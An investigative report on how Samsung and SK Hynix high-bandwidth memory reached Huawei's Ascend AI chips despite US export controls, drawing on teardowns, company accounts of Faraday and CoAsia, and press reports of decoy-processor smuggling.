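Before the December rule applied, most Chinese companies could buy "massive volumes" of HBM without a US licence, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Some restrictions on particular users and uses covered memory, but CSIS judged that they had little strategic effect. Baidu or Tencent could therefore have bought Samsung memory for its own ordinary use without breaking US rules, even in the last week of December.

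Huawei could not legally buy Korean memory even before the ban, because it was on the Entity List. Korean memory is an off-the-shelf chip made with US tools, and the State Department said that the 2020 extension of Huawei's restrictions was meant to stop the company from getting such chips, according to the law firm White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*.

The Korean companies appear to have understood this at the time. Lee reported in *Samsung and SK Hynix Suspend Semiconductor Transactions with Huawei* that the two companies were preparing to stop supplying Huawei on 15 September 2020. People in the industry considered further sales virtually impossible, and one senior executive told The Korea Times (2020) that there was "no option" but to suspend them.

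Yet four years later Huawei had millions of Samsung's stacks. CSIS writes that Huawei had ample time to acquire HBM "legally", but also that it may have bought through shell companies. Those statements are hard to reconcile, because if a shell company buys memory for Huawei, Huawei is the end user and the transfer needs a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) added 38 more Huawei affiliates and set a presumption of denial for licence applications involving them.

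Whether Samsung broke the rules depends on what it knew. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei ended up with 80% of the memory. Even so, most of Samsung's sales could have been lawful if it sold to unlisted distributors and had no reason to suspect that they were buying for Huawei. Any sales to the 13 chip developers that BIS had listed in October 2023 may also have been unlawful.

By August 2024, Reuters had reported that Huawei was using Samsung HBM2E in its Ascend chips. The report did not prove that Samsung knew where any particular order was going, but it made ignorance harder to claim and gave the company reason to ask more questions about large orders from resellers.

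The Bureau of Industry and Security also applied its new red-flag guidance from 2 December, four weeks before the HBM licence requirement took effect. So throughout the final rush, a seller that did not know who would end up with the memory was already supposed to find out before shipping it.

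## What do teardowns show about the memory inside Ascend chips?

Teardowns provide the best physical evidence that Huawei's accelerators contain Korean memory. In 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes chips apart, found Samsung memory in one Ascend 910C and SK Hynix memory in another. The teardowns don't show who sold the memory or when it reached China, and memory bought before the ban could account for everything TechInsights has reported.

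### How a laboratory identifies a memory stack

Analysts X-ray the package and remove its lid to see which pieces of silicon it holds, some of which may have no function. The original Ascend 910 had one AI processor die, one input-output die, four memory stacks and two blank "dummy" dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

The next step is to look inside the stack. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes the firm's examination of Micron memory from an Nvidia accelerator. The firm cut through the stack to expose the layers, studied them with an electron microscope and stripped away material one layer at a time. The stack had twelve memory dies of 24 gigabits each, 36 GB in all, above a base die. TechInsights also measured the spacing of the connections and analysed the materials between the layers.

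Those materials help identify the maker. Samsung bonds its layers with a solid film, while SK Hynix has filled the gaps between layers with a liquid moulding compound since HBM2E. Memory makers also commonly put names or part codes in the metal of their dies, which analysts can compare with those on parts of known origin. The number of layers and the capacity of each die help establish the generation. For example, a 16 GB stack of HBM2E normally has eight 16-gigabit dies.

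Analysts compare a logic die's circuit layout and transistor dimensions with those of known chips. TechInsights already had a reference for Huawei's designs from its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, which covers the original 910, made by TSMC.

Photographs of a chip's layout are not enough to identify the factory that made it. A chip enthusiast known as Kurnalsalts published images showing that the 910B had fewer processor cores than the 910, and Tom's Hardware described the 910B as a product of SMIC. TechInsights later found a 910B with a TSMC die. Both accounts may be right about the chips they describe, since Patel and colleagues count Ascend dies from both factories.

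### What TechInsights found

TechInsights released its analysis of the 910B on 9 October 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had found a logic die made by TSMC in at least one of Huawei's accelerators, citing people familiar with the teardown.

Bloomberg's article does not mention the memory. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites an anonymous industry insider who said that the 910B used HBM2E. This claim is plausible given the chip's specifications, but it is not a laboratory result and does not identify the memory maker.

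The evidence on the 910C is better. On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained the chip and completed its first analyses, which it sold to subscribers. The announcement did not name any suppliers. On 3 October, Bloomberg Law reported, based on a statement from TechInsights, that the firm had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in "multiple samples". TSMC had made the logic dies, and the HBM was an older generation. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies it as HBM2E, which matches the bandwidth in Huawei's specification.

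| Chip | Packages examined | Maker of the logic die | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, 2024 | At least one | TSMC | No maker named in press reports |
| 910C, 2025 | More than one | TSMC | HBM2E, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another |

Investing.com's *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025) says that memory from Samsung and SK Hynix was in separate samples of the 910C. This means that Huawei had at least two makers' stacks to draw on and could build the same product with either. Some articles give the impression that a single 910C held both companies' memory, including Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, which describes the analysis of only one chip.

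Two samples say almost nothing about how much each company supplied. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Samsung directly supplied 88% of China's foreign stacks. If Huawei's supply had the same split and each package used only one maker's memory, two 910Cs chosen at random would include one of each about 22% of the time:

2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21, or 0.22 before rounding the shares

Even if Samsung's share were 97% or 3%, the result would occur about 6% of the time. The samples were also probably not random, because TechInsights had to take whatever chips it could get.

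### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In its first report on the 910B, Bloomberg said it was unclear how or when Huawei had obtained the TSMC die. It may have come from a stockpile. Huawei had bought large numbers of TSMC chips before the restrictions tightened in 2020, and it used one of them in a laptop it released in late 2023.

A better explanation emerged within days. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC identical to the one in the 910B, according to a Reuters report summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which is linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment. Bitmain's co-founder Micree Zhan reportedly owned more than 20% of Sophgo.

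Industry sources told the Taiwanese outlet TechNews that a third party ordered the chips from TSMC and shipped them to China, where another company separated the dies and packaged them into AI processors. If that is right, the logic dies and the memory were packaged together only in China, so the Sophgo orders explain where the logic dies came from but not how the memory reached China.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that most likely ended up with Huawei, the South China Morning Post reports. SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The sum works because a 910B has one of these dies and a 910C has two:

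800,000 × 1 + 1,050,000 × 2 = 2.9 million dies

The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion, because US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reported that the government had taken no official action against TSMC. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had been fined, but the earlier reports describe only a possible penalty.

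The Sophgo case also shows why the memory is harder to trace. A logic die is custom-made, so its manufacturer can match a die from a teardown to a customer's order. HBM is a standard product that Samsung or SK Hynix may sell to many customers in identical form, so a Samsung stack found in a 910C doesn't identify its buyer the way the logic die identified Sophgo.

### What the companies said

TSMC responded to the 910B findings by saying it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. It had also contacted the US Commerce Department about the matter, and on 23 October 2024 it said it had informed the US and Taiwanese governments.

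After the 910C teardown, TSMC said that the chip used the die TechInsights had identified in its October 2024 analysis, not a newer or more advanced one. It added that production and shipments of that die had since stopped, according to Notebookcheck. This matters for the memory because the logic dies in the 910C samples could therefore be much older than the finished packages.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still had access to TSMC for other products in 2025, with shell companies ordering networking chips, and that it had also managed to have a data-centre processor made there. The Ascend teardowns don't test these claims.

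Huawei said in 2024 that it had not produced any chips "via TSMC" since the US tightened its rules in 2020, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". The second claim seems misleading. Huawei never held a launch event, but the Chinese company iFlytek unveiled a server with the 910B in August 2023, and Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units that year, according to TrendForce figures cited by Bloomberg.

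Samsung and SK Hynix both responded to the 910C findings by saying they follow US export rules, according to GMX. SK Hynix said in 2023, when its memory appeared in a Huawei phone, that it had not dealt with Huawei since the US imposed its restrictions.

These statements can all be true even if the teardowns are right. TSMC sold to Sophgo, and a memory maker could likewise have sold to a distributor that it believed was supplying another customer. Only Sophgo denied any "direct or indirect" business with Huawei, and that denial is hard to reconcile with the matching dies.

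### Stockpile or later supply?

News outlets drew different conclusions from the same 910C teardown. GMX wrote that Huawei appeared to have used stockpiled foreign technology, while Notebookcheck called the Korean parts "smuggled", although its article also mentions a stockpile. The physical evidence does not favour either description.

The stockpile was certainly large enough to supply the samples. Each Ascend die of this generation needs four memory stacks, whether Huawei uses it in a 910B or pairs it with another in a 910C. The 2.9 million dies from TSMC would therefore need:

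2.9 million × 4 = 11.6 million stacks

That is less than the 13 million foreign stacks SemiAnalysis attributes to China and slightly more than the 10.4 million Epoch AI attributes to Huawei. Even 10.4 million stacks would have been enough for about 90% of Huawei's TSMC dies.

The timing is also consistent with Huawei using stockpiled memory. TechInsights had the 910C by 25 August 2025, so Huawei's packaging partners must have assembled that first sample by then. Huawei needed an estimated 7.8 million stacks for all of 2025, allowing for packaging losses, and the stockpile could have covered most or all of that, so it did not need newly imported memory to build a few hundred thousand chips by the summer.

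However, it may have used some. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung HBM still reached China after the rule took effect, attached to other chips. A stack that arrived in February 2025 could have been used on the same production line as one bought the previous summer, and the two would look alike under a microscope if Samsung had made them to the same design.

The TSMC die beside the memory doesn't show when the memory arrived. TSMC stopped deliveries in October 2024, but Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stockpile of dies to last until about mid-2026. A packaging company could therefore have joined a logic die delivered in 2024 to memory that arrived in 2025.

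SemiAnalysis traces most of the stockpile to direct sales by Samsung, and the trade it describes after the ban also involved Samsung memory, so the SK Hynix stacks in the sample must have come from somewhere else. A reseller could have bought them well before December 2024, while most Chinese companies still needed no licence, or they could have come through a later channel that nobody has described in detail.

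### What a date code would change

TechInsights has found SK Hynix memory in Huawei phones before, and in that case it could tell more about when the memory was made. In 2023 it took apart several models, including the Mate 60 Pro, the Mate X3 and the P60 Pro. According to The Asia Business Daily's *US Analysis Firm*, it found memory that SK Hynix had made after 2021, though the company had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

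Given those dates, Huawei could not have stockpiled the chips before the 2020 cutoff, because they did not yet exist. The dates did not show how SK Hynix's chips got into the phones, which the company said it was investigating.

The public accounts of the 910C teardown give no manufacturing dates for the Korean stacks, but it may be possible to obtain them. Packages often have a code for the year and week printed on the outside. The industry standard for HBM also gives each stack an electronic identity register containing codes for the maker, the year and week of manufacture, and a serial number, but reading it requires a working stack and access to its test connections. A year printed in the metal of a memory die is less useful because it usually refers to the design and stays the same for years of production.

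A stack made in 2025 or later would prove that some foreign memory reached Huawei after the ban, but not that the original sale was illegal. Samsung, for example, might have sold the stack lawfully outside China, and a later owner might have sent it to Huawei. The manufacturer should be able to use the serial number to look up the stack's first customer, but TechInsights would need Samsung or SK Hynix to open its sales records.

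An earlier date would be much less informative, because only the later dates can rule anything out. A stack made in June 2024 might have reached China that August or sat in a Taiwanese warehouse until the following spring.

More samples would help as well. SemiAnalysis attributes 1.6 million of the 13 million stacks it counts to sources other than Samsung's direct sales. Suppose all 1.6 million arrived after the ban and Huawei used them in 12% of its packages. Two packages chosen at random would then both lack these stacks 77% of the time. A laboratory would need to open about 23 packages for a 95% chance of finding at least one that contained them. Even then, it would recognise the memory only if the date was late enough.

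Huawei plans to make about 600,000 more 910Cs in 2026, according to a Chinese press report cited by TrendForce, and Epoch AI expects the old stockpile to run out during the year. A 910C from the end of that production run would so be a better test than the chips TechInsights opened in 2025. Analysts could also check for remelted solder or damaged contacts, which might show that someone had removed the memory from another package.

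### Whose memory is in the Ascend 950?

No teardown of the 950PR or 950DT appears to have been published, so claims about where their memory comes from rest on Huawei's statements, product specifications and inferences by outsiders.

Huawei says both chips use its own memory. TrendForce reports the names as HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. Neither name identifies the factory that makes the DRAM. A company can design a memory product, or only the base die and the connections, and buy the memory dies from someone else.

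*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that Huawei is shipping its own HBM "without a named source" and that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. Huawei could be using foreign DRAM, but the memory could also come from an undisclosed Chinese supplier or be a product that Huawei calls HBM and others would not.

The last explanation is the most likely for the 950PR, whose memory appears closer to LPDDR than to HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory may come from CXMT, which by early 2026 was producing enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of these chips. The purported photograph of the 950PR cannot show who made the memory.

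The 950DT is more important for tracing foreign HBM, because its bandwidth requires fast stacks. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is that 240,000 of these chips will use memory from two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, and 80,000, a quarter of the total, will use smuggled foreign memory. The smuggled share is an assumption about supply, since nobody has reported finding a foreign stack in a 950DT.

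A teardown could show fairly directly whether Huawei's HBM contains foreign memory dies, because analysts could examine those dies separately from the base die. A Huawei-designed base die would not hide Samsung or SK Hynix memory stacked above it. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to disclose a new HBM design, but the disclosure will not show who made the memory dies unless the company also names its suppliers.

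Teardowns of later chips may be harder to generalise from. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its AI chips. If those customers buy from different brokers, two accelerators with the same model number could contain memory that came from different makers and reached China by different routes. A laboratory would then need to know who ordered each sample before drawing conclusions about Huawei's own supply.

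## Did Samsung memory reach China through a Taiwanese distributor and design firm in 2025?

The teardowns so far cannot show whether a Samsung stack reached Huawei before or after the ban, but company accounts may contain traces of later sales. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis alleged that Samsung's HBM2E was still reaching China through three Taiwanese companies: the distributor CoAsia Electronics, the chip design firm Faraday Technology and the packaging house SPIL. This is the best-documented allegation of supply after the ban, and Faraday's revenue jumped at the time it describes. However, no court or regulator appears to have ruled that any of these companies broke the law, and Faraday denies that it did.

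### The alleged route

Patel and colleagues describe CoAsia as the only distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China. They say it sent HBM2E to Faraday, which had SPIL package the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die. By their account, Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could desolder the stacks and reuse them. They also suspect that the packages used weak solder with a low melting point to make this easier. Reuse would depend on the stacks surviving removal.

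A SemiAnalysis article in April called the shipments "technically allowed" and described the logic die only as cheap. In September, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the chips "non-functional" and the trade smuggling. The difference matters because the route depends on a US exemption for co-packaged chips whose dominant function is processing. That exemption could arguably cover a slow but working processor, but not a die that computes nothing.

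The age of the logic die does not show which description is right. Nvidia's first data-centre processor with HBM, announced in 2016, also used a 16-nanometre die, and a chip for networking or signal processing may need fast memory but not the newest transistors.

### What each company would have had to know

| Company | Ordinary business | What it would have had to know in a deliberate scheme |
|---|---|---|
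| Samsung | Makes HBM and sells it to chip companies and distributors | CoAsia's customer was buying memory to send on to China |
| CoAsia | Distributes Samsung components | Faraday's packages were a way to deliver the memory |
| Faraday | Designs custom chips and arranges their production | The logic die was there mainly to carry the memory |
| SPIL | Packages and tests chips for other companies | The customer wanted a package that was easy to take apart |

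The alleged steps, buying Samsung memory from a distributor and sending it to SPIL, would be routine in Faraday's lawful business. In September 2023, Faraday launched a service for 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer (Faraday Technology, 2023). Faraday supplies the interposer, combines dies from several makers and secures production capacity at UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and at Taiwanese packaging houses.

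Faraday ordered the package, so it was in the best position to know whether the processor made sense. A Chinese customer could still have deceived it with a plausible specification, such as one for a networking chip. That defence would be much weaker if Faraday had asked for solder chosen to make the memory easy to remove. SPIL would also have known which solder was chosen, but packaging houses normally build what the customer specifies, and low-temperature solder has ordinary uses, such as reducing warping in large packages.

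CoAsia and Samsung were further from the finished product, and neither needed a US licence for a sale within Taiwan unless it had reason to know that the memory would go on to China. A large order for an old generation of memory, placed just after the ban, should still have prompted questions. If any of the four companies knew that the memory was for Huawei, the weak processor would not have protected that company.

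### The jump in Faraday's revenue

Faraday's revenue was NT$2.95 billion (US$91.5 million) in the fourth quarter of 2024 (Faraday Technology, *Faraday Reports Full Year 2024 Results*, 2025). It rose to NT$7.44 billion in the first quarter of 2025, the first full quarter under the ban (Quartr, *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary*, 2025). It then fell to NT$4.51 billion in the second quarter (Quartr, *Faraday Technology (3035) Q2 2025 earnings summary*, 2025) and NT$3.24 billion in the third (Faraday Technology, *Faraday Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results*, 2025). In the first quarter of 2026 it was NT$2.59 billion, lower than before the surge (Washinmura, *Faraday Announces Board Approval of Q1 2026 Consolidated Financial Report*, 2026).

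Amounts in the table are in millions of New Taiwan dollars. "Production" is revenue from chips that Faraday had manufactured for customers, and excludes design fees and licences. Some gross profit figures are revenue multiplied by the published margin.

| Quarter | Revenue | Production | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 2,884 | about 1,790 | 1,338 | 46.4% |
| Q4 2024 | 2,953 | 2,184 | 1,265 | 42.8% |
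| Q1 2025 | 7,438 | 6,581 | 1,508 | 20.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 4,512 | 3,811 | 1,092 | 24.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 3,236 | 2,331 | 1,074 | 33.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,589 | Not given | 1,224 | 47.3% |

Almost all the growth came from production. Faraday attributed about NT$5.1 billion, or 78.1%, of its production revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to AI and high-performance computing. That is more than twice its production revenue from all chips in the previous quarter, so AI-related products must account for most of the increase. A package containing HBM could fall into this category whether or not its processor was useful.

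The margins give a better idea of what Faraday was selling. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, its gross profit grew far less than its revenue:

(1,508 − 1,265) ÷ (7,438 − 2,953) = 243 ÷ 4,485 = 5.4%

Faraday thus kept only about NT$5 of every extra NT$100 it took in, before overheads. It must have spent most of the rest on parts and services from other companies, as it would if it were selling packages with expensive memory and a cheap logic die. But a design firm that buys HBM for a client's genuine processor would also have low margins.

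Faraday does not appear to have earned the high markup a smuggler could charge, either. Its extra gross profit was about US$7.5 million at the exchange rate Faraday used for the previous quarter. If Chinese buyers were paying far more than the normal price for scarce memory, most of the difference went to someone else.

SemiAnalysis also seems to have had evidence other than the revenue, probably from industry contacts. In September, Patel and colleagues wrote that they had privately disclosed the scheme in late January 2025, though they did not say to whom. Taiwanese listed companies publish each month's revenue early in the following month, so Faraday and CoAsia had not yet reported any sales from after the ban. Faraday's later results fitted the SemiAnalysis account, which makes the allegation more credible than if SemiAnalysis had simply noticed a jump in revenue and looked for a cause.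 However, only SemiAnalysis has vouched for the January disclosure, and it has not published invoices, shipping records or a teardown of a package.

### How much CoAsia's revenue can show

CoAsia is much harder to assess. Patel and colleagues wrote that its revenue had "exploded" since the start of 2025 and included a chart based on company data, but gave no figures in the text. For the period before the ban, Stock Analysis' *CoAsia Electronics Corp. (TPEX:8096)* lists revenue of NT$28.25 billion in 2024, including NT$6.83 billion in the fourth quarter.

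Faraday's accounts show that its production costs rose by NT$4.24 billion between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. If Faraday had spent all of that on memory from CoAsia, and CoAsia had booked the sales in the same quarter, CoAsia's revenue would have risen by 62%. The expected increase is smaller because the logic dies and packaging also cost money. A much larger increase would mean that CoAsia had other growing customers or product lines, while a much smaller one would mean that Faraday had bought most of its extra parts elsewhere.

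CoAsia's sales were already changing for reasons unrelated to the ban, growing 26% in 2024 after shrinking in each of the two previous years. The company also sells many components besides HBM. Its revenue in any one quarter is therefore weaker evidence than Faraday's combination of higher sales and a collapsing margin.

CoAsia also cannot have been the main channel for the stockpile that China built before the ban, unless it recorded only its commissions as revenue. SemiAnalysis says Samsung sold China 7 million stacks in about a month. At $240 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's low assumption, those stacks would have cost $1.68 billion, or about NT$54 billion. CoAsia's revenue from all products that quarter was about an eighth of that amount. This fits SemiAnalysis's account that Samsung supplied most of the stockpile directly.

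Epoch AI treats CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue above a normal baseline as income from smuggled memory, though it calls the resulting estimate "highly speculative". Adding the two companies' excess revenue together would count the same stacks twice, once when CoAsia sold them to Faraday and again when Faraday sold the packages. Epoch AI also describes Faraday, a design firm, as a Samsung distributor. It assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, but SemiAnalysis's allegation concerns HBM2E.

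SPIL's role would barely show in the accounts of its parent, ASE Technology Holding, which had revenue of NT$611 billion, according to Stock Analysis. Faraday's extra revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was less than 1% of that, and packaging fees would have been only part of that increase.

### Could lawful business explain the jump?

Faraday Technology gave a lawful explanation for its growth before SemiAnalysis published its article. On 21 February 2025, it forecast that first-quarter revenue might more than double because of mass production of advanced packages and higher design fees. The forecast shows that Faraday told investors openly about the growth and its source. It does not show what the packages were for, because the quarter was already half over and Faraday would have known about its orders whether or not they were genuine.

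Some of this business also began before the ban. In October 2024, Faraday Technology announced in *Faraday and Kiwimoore Succeed in 2.5D Packaging Project for Mass Production* that a packaging platform it developed with Kiwimoore, a Shanghai company that designs networking chips, had entered production. Advanced packaging helped raise Faraday's production revenue by 22% in the fourth quarter, while a change in product mix lowered its gross margin. Most Chinese companies could still buy loose HBM legally then, so they had little reason to pay for decoy processors. If the sales in early 2025 came from an expansion of the same work, Faraday may have been supplying a genuine product, but nothing published links the Kiwimoore project to the later surge.

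Designing and manufacturing a new 16-nanometre chip usually takes well over a year, and manufacturing alone takes months. To have packages on the way to China by January 2025, the companies would have needed to start before the rule was announced or use an existing die. An early start is possible, because Chinese buyers had been expecting controls on HBM for much of 2024. Using an existing die would be faster and cheaper, and the die might come from a project that had started out as a real product.

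Price increases explain much less. Faraday's production revenue tripled in one quarter, so if volumes had not changed, its average price would have had to triple. If Faraday had just charged more, its margin would have gone up. It could have been passing on higher memory costs, but the price of HBM2E would have had to rise several times over almost overnight. Price changes are more of a problem in interpreting CoAsia's revenue, especially in 2026, when a shortage pushed up memory costs.

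Customers may also have hurried their orders to get ahead of US tariffs or because they feared tighter export rules. If they had only moved up orders planned for later in 2025, Faraday's revenue should then have dropped well below its usual level. Instead it stayed above the fourth-quarter 2024 figure for three quarters, by a total of NT$6.3 billion, and fell short of it by less than NT$0.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A single large order on a short deadline fits the accounts better. A Chinese company with a lawful product, or a company that wanted only the memory, might have placed such an order while it could still get the memory.

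Faraday probably sold a large quantity of packages with expensive bought-in parts in early 2025, and HBM is a likely candidate for the most expensive part. The accounts do not show who made the memory, who the customers were, or whether anyone took the packages apart. The evidence that the packages were decoys comes almost entirely from SemiAnalysis's unnamed sources.

### What the companies said

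Faraday denied wrongdoing, saying that it had broken no rule and had no direct or indirect business with Huawei.

The first part of that denial is compatible with much of the original allegation, since SemiAnalysis itself had described the shipments as technically allowed. The second part rules out Huawei as a customer but not other Chinese buyers. Patel and colleagues had written that the packages went to China and that "Chinese companies" could recover the memory, without naming the company that bought them from Faraday. If an unlisted Chinese firm bought the packages and later passed the memory to Huawei, Faraday might have believed its denial. A fuller answer would cover whether Faraday shipped packages with Samsung HBM2E to any Chinese customer, what the processor did and how many stacks each package held.

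Samsung has made only general statements, such as its response to the 910C teardown. According to an account on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry forum, the South Korean memory makers also said at the time that they no longer supplied Huawei with restricted parts. That statement does not address whether CoAsia sold HBM2E to Faraday, and it could be accurate even if the whole allegation is true, because Samsung's customer would have been CoAsia.

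CoAsia and ASE do not appear to have answered the allegation in comparable detail. CoAsia could clarify how much HBM2E it sold to Faraday and when, and SPIL could provide the package drawings, the number of stacks in each package and the type of solder.

### Has the trade stopped?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues said they believed this route had closed, since revenues had returned to normal. They credited the closure to their own private and public disclosures, but said HBM could still be smuggled from other sources.

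Faraday's accounts support the first claim, but the return to normal took longer than the article suggests. Faraday had its record quarter after the private disclosure in late January, so the disclosure did not stop the growth. SemiAnalysis published the allegation on 16 April, but Faraday's second-quarter revenue was still 53% above its level at the end of 2024, possibly because it was completing orders already in production. Third-quarter revenue was only 10% higher than at the end of 2024, and gross profit was 15% lower, which suggests that some of the low-margin work continued into the summer.

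Faraday's unusual business had disappeared by the first quarter of 2026. Chen reported in *Faraday Technology posts profit decline in the first quarter* that revenue was 12% below its late-2024 level and that the gross margin was the highest in 13 quarters. This is also a problem for the part of Epoch AI's estimate that assumes smuggling continued in 2026, because Faraday had no excess revenue that quarter, compared with the end of 2024, from which to infer any. The estimate for that period would have to rely on CoAsia, whose revenue rises with memory prices, or on some other channel.

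The accounts also don't show why the work ended. Publicity may have scared off Faraday or its suppliers, or a customer may have received everything it ordered. Anyone still in the trade could have moved to a different distributor and design firm, and the revenue of the original two would not show it.

No US, Taiwanese or South Korean authority appears to have announced an inquiry into this route. That is weak evidence in the companies' favour. US export investigations can take years and often stay confidential. Even if the shipments broke US rules, prosecutors in Taiwan and South Korea might have had no domestic offence to investigate, because neither country's law fully matched the US rules. Taiwan's restrictions on supplying Huawei came after most of Faraday's unusual sales.

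## How does memory travel attached to weak processors, and can it be recovered?

Faraday's unusual revenue had disappeared by early 2026, but by then anyone in the trade could have read how the alleged scheme worked. In November 2026, smugglers described their own version to The Information, a US technology news site. *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* says the technique has "begun to catch on". In their version, private traders attach HBM3E, a much newer memory than the HBM2E in the Taiwanese case, to decoy processors, send the packages to Hong Kong, and have the memory removed in mainland China.

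Foreign high-bandwidth memory probably does reach China attached to weak processors, but nobody has published evidence of how much. Workshops could plausibly recover some of the memory if the packages were designed to be taken apart. The claim that the trade is "technically legal" may hold for an unsuspecting supplier, but not for a smuggler who knows the plan.

### From the design firm to the workshop

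TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* describes a smuggler in his 40s who speaks Chinese and Korean and has worked in the Korean chip industry. He runs what appears to be an ordinary chip design firm. Its processors are too weak for any data centre to buy, but they give the firm a reason to order HBM in volume.

Stan (2026), in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*, describes the rest of the route:

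1. Packaging houses in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join Samsung and SK Hynix memory to the weak processors.
2. The packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for processors.
3. Couriers and commuters carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots.
4. Workshops heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw away the processors.

The Korean journalist 서 (2026) reports in *“韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* that the buyers are mainly Huawei's customers, some of whom Huawei has told to find their own memory.

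Couriers could carry a lot of memory this way. Suppose a suitcase holds 100 packages with six stacks each, or 600 stacks. Epoch AI assumed that smuggled memory would supply 80,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. Those chips need 320,000 stacks, or 400,000 if only 80% of Huawei's packages work. If half the stacks broke during removal, couriers would have to carry 800,000 a year, or fewer than four suitcases a day. Hundreds of thousands of people cross between Hong Kong and the mainland daily.

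Buying the memory looks much harder. HBM3E is in short supply worldwide, and a small firm with an unsaleable processor would have trouble explaining an order for hundreds of thousands of stacks. The smuggler may therefore be buying far fewer stacks or using distributors who ask few questions. The retellings of The Information's report do not explain how he gets the memory.

### Can the smugglers be believed?

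Many outlets covered the story within two days, but they were all repeating The Information, so their coverage doesn't confirm it. The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with Huawei's supply chain, and said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear. TechRadar objected that the report "leans heavily on anonymous dealers" and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates.

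One smuggler who orders memory in South Korea told The Information, as 서 recounts, that several rivals now use his route and that the added traffic makes it easier for regulators to notice. He expects South Korea and the United States to toughen enforcement, and plans to sell most of his shares in his company next year. People rarely invent stories that could get them prosecuted, but the planned sale gives him a reason to make the business sound profitable.

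The broker who supplied the price also has an interest, because he gains if buyers think memory is scarce. He said that he did not consider himself a smuggler and that he was contributing to his country.

Huawei's customers may be better witnesses, since they are on the buying side. They could confirm that Korean memory is on offer and at what price, but they might not know how it crossed the border. The description of the decoy processors probably comes only from the smugglers.

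SemiAnalysis's 2025 allegation against Faraday and its suppliers offers some support, because it involved the same basic method. The support is not fully independent, since the smugglers could have read the allegation and copied the method. If they did, the publicity that reportedly ended one channel also helped others set up new ones.

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, as they had said after the 910C teardown. The Information warned that both could still face US scrutiny if their memory turns up in Chinese AI chips, according to 한 (2026), in *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*.

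A single intercepted package would be better evidence than more interviews, because an examiner could count the memory stacks, see how the packaging house attached them and test whether the processor worked.

### What does a $4,000 stack say about scarcity?

The Shenzhen broker said that an HBM3E stack sold in China for "several hundred dollars" a year ago and now costs about $4,000. If the earlier price was between $300 and $900, the price has risen 4- to 13-fold.

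At Epoch AI's conservative $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack of HBM3E would cost $360 and a 36 GB stack $540 through normal channels. The earlier price for smuggled memory, from late 2025, was only a little higher, which is surprising because the ban had been in force for most of a year. A plausible reason is that Huawei still had its stockpile of HBM2E and was mainly making the 910C, which could not use HBM3E.

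By late 2026 the stockpile was running down, Huawei's newer chips needed faster memory, and customers who wanted those chips had few alternatives to Korean memory stacks.

Part of the increase is unrelated to export controls. The price of ordinary DRAM rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to AI Frontiers, because memory makers had moved production to HBM. But even if the normal price of a 36 GB stack had tripled to $1,620, the Shenzhen price would still be about two and a half times that amount.

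The higher price also makes removal worthwhile even when it destroys many stacks. A smuggler breaks even when the share of stacks that survive equals the total cost per stack, including the memory, decoy processor, packaging and transport, divided by the selling price. The table uses $600 for the earlier price.

| Total cost per stack | Survival rate needed at $600 | Survival rate needed at $4,000 |
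|---|---|---|
| $540 | 90% | 14% |
| $1,000 | Loss at any rate | 25% |
| $2,000 | Loss at any rate | 50% |

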